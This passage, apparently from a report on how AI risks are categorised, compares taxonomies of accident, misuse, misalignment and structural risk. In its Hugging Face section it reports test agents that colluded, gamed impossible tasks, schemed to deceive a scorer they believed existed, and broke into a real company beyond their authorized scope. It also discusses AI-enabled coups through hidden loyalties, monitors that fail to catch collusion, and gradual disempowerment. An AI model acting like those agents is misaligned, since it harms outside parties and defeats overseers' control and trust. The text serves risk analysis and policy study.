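The cases so far have involved doubts about human intentions. A misaligned system may itself act on purpose, against its developer's instructions. Under the 2016 definition this is still an accident, because the designer intended something else. Google DeepMind now gives misalignment its own category, and the problem of defence is one possible reason for doing so.

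Sandia's engineers could rely on two unlikely conditions not arising together because a fire would produce both only by chance, whereas a person trying to set off the bomb would look for that combination. Suppose a computer system has 100 possible ways in, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being open by mistake. A random fault that hits one of them gets through 1 per cent of the time, but an intruder that tries them all finds at least one open 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The defender faces the same risk whether the intruder is a burglar or a program, and whether or not the program "wants" anything in the sense that people do.

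Unauthorized use is the older military term that best fits misaligned behaviour. Kahn classed unauthorized use as accidental war because he took the government's point of view, and AI researchers similarly classed misaligned behaviour as an accident because they took the designer's. There is no sign that they borrowed this approach from him, but both categories include deliberate acts by a person or a system.

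### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The main independent account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

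OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw, and under the instructions any other method would count as a failure. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks.

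The agents did not submit these answers and stop, because they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 also wanted to help their fellow agents.

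Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a real company, so this was not misuse. But to Hugging Face the event looked much like a deliberate attack, because the intruders tried one approach after another and shared whatever worked.

The case fits the definition of an accident, and some of the remedies that category suggests are sensible, such as having OpenAI remove the impossible tasks. But clearer wording would probably not have helped much, because the agents understood their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, on the grounds that it would manipulate a person. These objections rarely changed what the agents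 did. Between three and six considered reporting the misconduct to a human, but none tried to.

Some of the agents resembled Wohlstetter's enemy with nothing to lose by attacking, because the threat of a failing mark could hardly deter an agent that expected to fail anyway. Agents that had already seen a cheated answer thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. Other agents recruited several of them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own attempts, and one that agreed wrote that its own utility was perhaps already near zero.

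The structural perspective also helps explain the behavior of the agents themselves. Removing any one of them would probably have made little difference. Others had set up a message board about five hours before the main one, so the agents would probably have found one another even without the main board's founder. Their situation pushed many of them the same way, since they had impossible tasks, large budgets and many other agents already at work. But they cooperated too well for this to be a security dilemma.

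That cooperation also makes it harder to use AI systems as guards. The two-man rule for nuclear weapons fails if the two people agree to break it, and here hundreds of agents agreed. METR faced this problem itself, because the transcripts were too long for people to read and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators noticed no such lies, but the percentages and motives in their account still deserve some caution.

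### What OpenAI knew

From the company's side, the break-in was not structural under the one-actor test. OpenAI chose the test, the models and the conditions, and it could have prevented the attack by itself. OpenAI's degree of fault is still unsettled.

The events before the attack make it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble. By OpenAI's account to METR, an agent had gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated and made repairs. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The repairs count in OpenAI's favour, but whoever approved the restart had reason to know that agents had recently gained access they were not allowed to have. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block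 hacking, because a test of hacking skill needs a model that will hack. METR thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. It had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, however, so its investigation does not show whether the precautions were reasonable.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable because the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The legal claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, but the conduct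 the state describes is recklessness. If the company merely failed to understand what the earlier incidents meant, negligence would be the better word. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company referred to "misaligned model activity" and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. This reply is some defence against the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but a poor one against the charge that the danger was foreseeable, because each laboratory can be expected to guard against a danger they all know about. The strength of the second charge depends largely on whether the laboratories knew of the danger before July.

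Bonta would not let the company blame its agents, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). One can accept this and still regard the agents as something like an adversary. The common law has long dealt with a similar combination. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, it acts on its own account and against its keeper's wishes, but the keeper has to pay even if he took every care with the cage.

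## How laboratories and governments changed the categories

Laboratories and governments have to act on the risks of AI, and they have redrawn the three categories to suit that work. A company choosing its defences needs to know where an attack might come from, while a regulator needs to know which companies to regulate. The later schemes keep misuse almost unchanged, divide accidents in new ways, and differ most in how they treat structural risks.

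### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, had in mind systems that match or exceed 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe, by then at the company, was one of the thirty authors. They describe four areas of risk:

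| Area | What happens | What drives the risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Train the system better, and restrict and monitor it in case the training fails |
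| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | Test, deploy in stages, and check actions before they take effect |
| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or systems together cause harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues wanted to group dangers that similar measures could reduce, so they divide loss of control among three categories. If somebody directs an AI system to escape human control, they call it misuse, because the defences resemble those against a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. It is misalignment if the system escapes without anyone directing it, and a structural risk if people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Humanity might end up equally powerless in all three cases, but a company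 would have to prevent each one differently.

The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and the company would then need defences against both the system and the criminal. Shah and colleagues therefore say that their list is not a categorization.

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a system "knows", in a very broad sense of the word. A system "knows" about a cause of harm if the cause is present in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it. A lending model that gives minority applicants lower scores is misaligned in this sense because some part of it responds to the applicant's group, even though the model has no plans or wishes. A system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the user was.

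By this definition, a cleaning robot is misaligned if it breaks a vase because its designer rewarded only speed, but it has made a mistake if it breaks a vase hidden under a dust sheet. Misalignment therefore includes much of what Amodei and colleagues had called accidents in 2016. The distinction is useful to engineers because they can look for misalignment by examining the model, but to prevent mistakes they also have to study where people will use it.

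The scheme works less well when the developer intends harm, a gap that a company can tolerate when planning the defences of its own models but a legislature could not. Suppose a government trains a system to identify dissidents. No user has defied the developer, the system has done what it was built to do, and the government could have prevented the harm by itself. Brundage and colleagues would have called this malicious use, because they judged harm from the victim's point of view. Shah and colleagues mention surveillance and lasting dictatorship among their structural risks, but they also describe structural risks as harms that no human intends, and dictators generally intend the surveillance.

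### What the company left out

Google DeepMind's plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and they expect it to work on AI mistakes too. They leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each danger in it tends to need its own remedy, and a developer cannot create the necessary norms and institutions by itself. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution, which makes structural risk a political problem as well as a technical one.

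Shah and colleagues expect their technical work to help indirectly. If engineers learn to train models to meet any given standard, lawmakers can set standards for those models, including ones too vague to write as a computer program. This division of labour is sensible up to a point, but a developer also competes in any race between developers, so it has some influence over the race even if it cannot end it. They seem to recognize this when they call for shared standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety".

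The paper's detailed discussion adds a condition missing from its short definition, which is that the causes of a structural risk work slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The paper cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe here, but the condition fits their 2019 article badly. A government that fears for its missile submarines in a crisis may have only minutes to decide. One could reply that navies will have time to hide their submarines better, because the technology for finding them will take years to develop. Even so, a definition built around slow change draws attention away from crises.

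The examples have shifted in the same direction. Shah and colleagues give eight, including artificial companions that distract people from real relationships, a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of our work, and moral values that stop changing because everyone consults the same assistant. Only one concerns the global balance of power. They write that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence by making attacks easier to deny.

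The 2025 plan discusses military danger mainly under mistakes. Shah and colleagues think a mistake could cause severe harm in military applications, because the stakes are extreme and competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had quoted Bob Work on the same pressure to illustrate structural risk. One remedy in the plan is to keep AI out of such situations, and it cites the American and Chinese leaders' affirmation that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would help against a faulty launch system but not against the use of AI to find submarines, because an analyst can do that and still leave every decision about firing to a human.

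### Systemic risks in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments and assessed evidence without recommending policies. Their categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include most of what Google DeepMind separates into misalignment and mistakes. Systemic risks come from deploying highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and the report covers two of them, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

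AI can do harm while working properly and serving people who mean well. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of doctors who used AI to help them detect tumours. Three months after the system was introduced, they were 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. By one estimate, AI could also affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, though the evidence on jobs was mixed at the end of 2025. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other research found that job prospects were worsening for younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

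These examples also show that a systemic risk need not be structural. A hospital worried about its doctors' skills could make them work without AI one day a week, whatever other hospitals did. But an employer who declines to automate may lose business to one who does, so wages could fall much as they would have anyway.

Bengio and colleagues discuss competition between companies and between countries under the heading of market failures, in the report's chapter on managing risk. The preceding chapter, on risks, has no section on races between developers, though its section on loss of control mentions competitive pressure to cut back on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues thus treat competition as making many other risks harder to manage. This is close to the structural perspective as Clarke and Whittlestone understood it, although the structural category is no longer there.

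The report has no separate section on military use or nuclear stability, partly because it covers general-purpose AI and the risks that emerge at the frontier of its capabilities. A system that only searches sonar recordings for submarines would be too specialized. The example that did most to motivate the structural category is therefore no longer on the list of risks. The glossary still defines the "offence-defence balance", the term that Jervis used for armies and missiles, but gives cybersecurity as the example.

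The boundaries of the systemic category are somewhat loose. The glossary defines it more broadly than the introduction does, including risks from how AI development changes "organisational practices". Under that definition, a race that makes companies careless could qualify. Bengio and colleagues also warn that many hospitals, banks and schools depend on the same few models, so one fault could harm all of them at once. This danger comes from widespread deployment, but they discuss it among the institutional challenges.

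### The same words in European law

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, complain that writers on AI use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. "Systemic risk" is an example of the jingle fallacy. In the European Union's AI Act, it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact. The Act uses this definition to decide which companies have extra legal duties, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

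A code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues would put loss of control under malfunctions and the others mainly under malicious use, so none of the four is a systemic risk in their sense. Falling wages caused by millions of ordinary AI systems would be hard to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the fall does not depend on the special capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

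| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| A system escapes its developer's control | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Automation lowers wages across an economy | Structural | Structural | Systemic risk | Probably not a systemic risk |
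| Companies cut testing to keep up with rivals | Structural | Structural | An obstacle to managing risk | At most a cause of systemic risk |
| AI exposes missile submarines | Structural | Uncertain | No heading | Exempt if the system is purely military |

### Schemes that kept conflict in view

Two schemes from 2023 paid more attention to rivalry between states. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that humans fail to control. The AI race category covers both armed forces and companies. It is narrower than structural risk because it leaves out harms, such as monopoly, that can arise without a race, but it is much easier to recognize.

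Organizational risks are the more original part of their scheme. These are accidents caused by how a company or laboratory works, for example by a weak safety culture. The crash in Tempe, which federal investigators traced to Uber's safety culture, fits this category better than structural risks. The category also addresses safety scientists' complaint that AI researchers look for the causes of accidents only inside the machine.

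Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote *AI and International Security* (2023) for diplomats. It described three ways AI could endanger peace between states: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Kahn had used escalation as a heading in 1960 and miscalculation in 1962. Proliferation, the spread of dangerous technology to more states and groups, was not one of his routes to war.

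The submarine case fits easily into UNIDIR's scheme. A government might miscalculate by wrongly concluding from AI analysis that an enemy had found its submarines, then escalate for fear of losing them. But the headings describe what happens between states, not who intended it or was at fault. A forged video, a faulty sensor or a correct but frightening intelligence report could each lead to escalation. An engineer would have to distinguish these causes, but diplomats may not need to if they only want a hotline that works in all three cases.

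China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) sorts risks by how directly they arise from the technology. Some are inherent in AI, some come from applying it, and others are wider effects of its use. The last group resembles what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks. The division depends little on intention, so it does not correspond closely to the one between accidents and misuse.

### Counting risks by intention

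With so many schemes available, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere tried to combine them. By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They classified the causes given in the documents by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

In the repository's first edition, from August 2024, about 35 per cent of 777 risks were intentional and 37 per cent unintentional. More than a quarter were neither, so accidents and misuse do not appear to cover nearly everything. These shares may have changed, because the collection has since more than doubled.

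The researchers used the label "other" when a document did not clearly state whether the harm was intentional. That quarter is therefore not the same as the structural risks. Job losses would get the label if a document listed them without stating whether employers expected them, but so would privacy violations listed without stating who committed them. Structural risks may receive any of the three labels. Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Job losses that a company expects its product to cause would be intentional, while a war that neither side foresaw would be unintentional.

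The coding also does not record how many actors it takes to cause a harm. A race between two companies and a fraud by one person are both coded as human in origin. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI systems, and that the documents they collected rarely explain how. Only 7 per cent of the documents, or about five, discuss risks from several AI systems interacting.

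All these figures measure which risks authors chose to list, not how often or how badly people are harmed. They are still useful evidence about the categories because they show that a large share of the literature describes risks without mentioning intention, the main difference between misuse and accidents.

The repository also sorts risks by effect into seven domains with 24 subdivisions. Most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural falls under socioeconomic and environmental harm. That domain lists competition between developers alongside inequality and the concentration of power, although competition is a cause of harm and inequality is a harm in itself.

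### What 272 experts feared

The same research group then asked experts to compare the 24 subdivisions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The method comes from strategic studies. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND and used it in the early 1950s to estimate how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount.

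Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

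| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competition thus ranked with weapons among the most severe risks. The order within the group means little, because the averages are almost identical and the margins of error overlap. When each expert could choose three main worries from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent and the concentration of power second with 23.5 per cent, while competition was not in the top five. Even with precautions in place, inequality and unemployment, another socioeconomic risk, had an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe,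 and environmental harm had a 12 per cent chance.

The percentages may be too high. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. A catastrophe could also mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less terrible. The risks overlap too. If a company rushes out a model that criminals use for a devastating cyberattack, the disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85), but Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the outcomes are probably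 correlated.

The comparison between the two scenarios is more informative, since the same experts judged both. With precautions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, while their estimates for the other three risks in the table fell by only about two-fifths. The larger drop is consistent with competition being a problem that nobody can solve alone, because the experts were imagining precautions by companies and governments in general, which is the collective action that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended.

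Concentration of power may be harder to correct than a race between companies because somebody gains from it. Every company in a race might welcome a rule that let them all slow down, but a company that already dominates its market has no such reason to accept a change. One expert observed that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This supports Shah and colleagues' view that structural risks need separate remedies.

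The experts gave the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other regulators, a high or primary share of the responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks, including the socioeconomic ones. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned them much less responsibility.

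## What the three categories leave out

Some AI dangers fit none of the three categories. Others fit one, but the remedies associated with that category won't work on them.

### Harm that the developer intends

None of the four areas of risk in Shah and colleagues' plan clearly covers harm that the developer intends, such as a government building a system to identify dissidents. The most serious case is a coup. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a very small group, perhaps a single person, could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy.

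Coups have always needed many helpers, because soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep working afterwards. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that need, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways they might make a coup possible. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to herself into systems that armies later buy. Those systems would pass every security test and then obey her when she attempted a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

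A plan is more likely to stay secret when it needs fewer helpers. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding a loyalty in a military system takes twenty engineers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan. The chance that it stays secret is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If AI does the work of eighteen engineers, leaving two, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

A coup by the head of an AI company would also fall outside Google DeepMind's four areas, but one can reply that the fault is in that company's definition of misuse, not in the category. The broader definitions of Zwetsloot and Dafoe and of Brundage and colleagues cover a coup regardless of who built the system. Google DeepMind's definition requires misuse to go against the developer's intent, but even this can be stretched to cover some hidden loyalties. A chief executive who secretly builds one into a system is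 defying the policy of the company, which is the developer. That argument fails if the board or the government approves the plan, but the broader definitions would still cover the coup.

The remedies for misuse are harder to extend to coups, because most of them give the developer more control. They include screening customers, guarding the model's weights and withholding the strongest systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider exclusive access to those systems one of the causes of coup risk. They want companies to check their models for hidden loyalties and share the most powerful ones with several independent parties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A company that restricts a model to keep it from terrorists may be making a coup easier. The coded locks on nuclear weapons had a similar limit, since they could not stop people who had the codes.

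A comment on the article adds that an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and can't easily use people to control it. A plan that begins as misuse could therefore end with the plotter losing control of the AI.

### Losing influence without a plot

Governments may stop depending on people even if nobody plans a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends Dafoe's worry that people will fare worse once states need their labour less to the economy, which also depends on people as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers might refuse an order and officials use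 their own judgement. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a state automates its army or civil service to keep up with its rivals. Those that hold back lose ground. In the milder version, people stay rich and still vote, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the extreme version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

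Repairing one part of the system can damage another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had already questioned the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be sudden. In what she called the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, which writers on AI usually treat as social harms, separate from existential risk.

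Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe financial crisis has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing such a collapse in a healthy society, and that each of six disruptions doubles the chance. After all six, the chance is 6.4 per cent. An analyst who studied the disruptions separately would find that each added only 0.1 percentage points, and might put the total at 0.7 per cent.

Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe develops, not who causes it. Of the six disruptions, two might be frauds, two software failures and two the result of competition between companies. All three categories would then contribute to one collapse, and an analyst who studied each category separately could miss it. Vredenburgh draws on the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* and suspects that many people in AI safety debates consider too few of the ways an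 existential threat could arise.

Her hypothesis still ends with a collapse that everyone would notice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that no collapse is necessary, because people could permanently lose their influence while the economy kept growing. This raises the question of whether gradual disempowerment is another name for structural risk.

There is a good case that gradual disempowerment is a structural risk. It meets the one-actor test almost by definition, since anyone who resists is displaced. Shah and colleagues already class a slow handover of decisions to AI as structural, and Dafoe's value erosion works through the same kind of competition. Kulveit and colleagues do not mention the 2019 article in their survey of related work, but they cite an earlier paper by Dafoe on how economic and military competition limits what societies can choose.

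Gradual disempowerment has structural causes, but the remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed for structural risks does not fit it. They relied on public institutions to change everyone's incentives. Kulveit and colleagues expect these institutions to lose their own reasons for serving citizens, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence them. The regulator that was supposed to ease the competitive pressure on developers would then be competing too. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI systems may own or decide, but expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more reason they have to get round it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

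The weakest part of the argument is how little it expects people to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process down. People organize against new technologies, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. He calls this a social singularity.

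Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public opinion, but many governments eventually restricted smoking, which supports Jedlička. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people were still indispensable then as workers and taxpayers, and that AI would take this leverage away. Much therefore depends on whether people resist early enough, while a strike or a tax revolt can still be effective. Jedlička has shown that they might, which makes the smooth decline less likely. But he also expects serious social conflict, so the future he describes is not obviously safer.

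### The people in the way

The categories of accident, misuse and structure all describe what causes harm. Specialists in natural disasters also ask who is in the way and how easily they are hurt. A weak earthquake under a badly built city can kill more people than a strong one in a desert. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this approach to existential risk. They argued that researchers had concentrated on hazards (the events that threaten us) and neglected vulnerability (whatever makes a society easy to damage) and exposure (how much of the society a hazard can reach).

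Another invented example shows how the three combine. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody uses AI to cut off the electricity of a million people, and one in a thousand of them would die. The expected loss is

0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 100 lives a year.

Halving any of the three numbers saves fifty lives. The police can try to catch the attackers, engineers can divide the grid so that a failure spreads less far, and hospitals can give batteries to patients who depend on machines at home. The batteries and the divided grid also help if the cause turns out to be a faulty program rather than an attacker. This is an advantage with AI because investigators often take months to find out what happened and may disagree about how to classify it.

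It is mostly true that people who use the existing categories already think about defence. Brundage and colleagues wanted more secure computer systems, and Google DeepMind's plan against misuse includes what the company calls societal readiness, for example using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. Vulnerability is not a kind of cause, so listing it beside accidents and misuse would make the list more confusing. Clarke and Whittlestone had good reasons to treat structure as a perspective, and the same reasons apply to vulnerability.

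Still, headings that are all about causes make it easy to forget the victims. Even Chin, whose dimensions include harm to outsiders, classes the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those directly involved. Perhaps he counts the targets of an attack as involved in it. But people who catch a deliberately released disease could be on another continent and have had no part in the attack.

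An older use of the word "structure" starts from the people harmed. It comes from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, which grew up partly in opposition to strategic studies. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he said that violence is present when people's physical and mental condition is worse than it could have been. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because nobody could have cured the disease, but a death from it today is, because medicine could have prevented it. Galtung called violence structural when no particular person does the harm.

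The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young described how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats near her work cost too much, so she buys a car and looks further away. She finds a place, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she has spent her savings on the car. Sandy faces homelessness, although everyone she has dealt with has acted lawfully and in ordinary ways.

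The structural category is meant for harm without a wrongdoer, so it seems to cover Sandy's case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably agree with Young on the facts of such cases. But in 2019 they wrote that "structural risks are also collective risks", so that even rivals can gain by working together to reduce them. This is true of a nuclear war that neither side wants, but much less true of Sandy's case, because the housing market that fails her makes other people richer. If AI lowers the wages of office workers and raises the income of shareholders, the workers may want a change that the shareholders have good reason to oppose. A government that treats the problem as a collective risk will look for an agreement that benefits everybody, which may not exist.

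Young also answers the developer who says its own restraint would change nothing. She distinguishes liability, which is blame for a particular past act, from the responsibility people share because their ordinary actions help sustain an unjust process. That responsibility is to join others in changing the process, and it is greater for those with more power. By this standard, a large AI company may be right that it can't end a race alone and still be at fault if it lobbies against a rule that would end it.

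### Misreading, provocation and how conflicts end

Strategists studied more than the causes of war. Jervis wrote a 1976 book about how leaders misread one another, for instance by mistaking confusion for a coordinated plan. Kahn described escalation in 1965 as a ladder of forty-four rungs. Iklé, who had worked on locks for nuclear weapons, later published *Every War Must End* (1971) because he thought governments planned how to start wars far more carefully than how to end them. Kahn's lists also included catalytic war, which a third party provokes.

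The AI scheme kept some of this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions about new technologies cover misunderstanding, and their nuclear and cyber examples both involve escalation. A defender of the scheme could add that a third party who forges a video to start a war is misusing AI.

The defence works for misperception and the early stages of escalation, which fit the structural perspective well, but it is weaker for provocation. Calling the forgery misuse directs attention to the forger, but the plot succeeds only if two governments are already willing to believe the worst of each other and have little time to check. A reliable hotline between them might do more good than a search for the culprit. The scheme also leaves out how a conflict ends, since the categories describe how harm begins. This omission matters because most of the deaths in a war may come after the first week.

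Several of these questions have come up again in research on how AI agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, though they could all have done better. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Kahn's lists have no counterpart to collusion, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face certainly colluded.

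The report by Hammond and colleagues clearly draws on strategic studies. It cites Fearon and Powell on promises that states cannot make credible, as well as Schelling and Jervis, and uses Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 as an example. It also follows a conflict through its stages. A conflict may start because one agent knows something the other doesn't, grow because each reacts to the other, and continue because neither can make a promise the other believes.

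The miscoordination that Hammond and colleagues describe can occur even when every agent follows its rules. In one experiment, they trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which could get worse because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own interests.

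Misperception recurs in several forms. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to overrule the system but trusted it. Information can also be lost as it passes from one system to the next. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote a hundred news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth version. Newer models would probably lose less, but a general who receives a summary of a summary has a similar problem.

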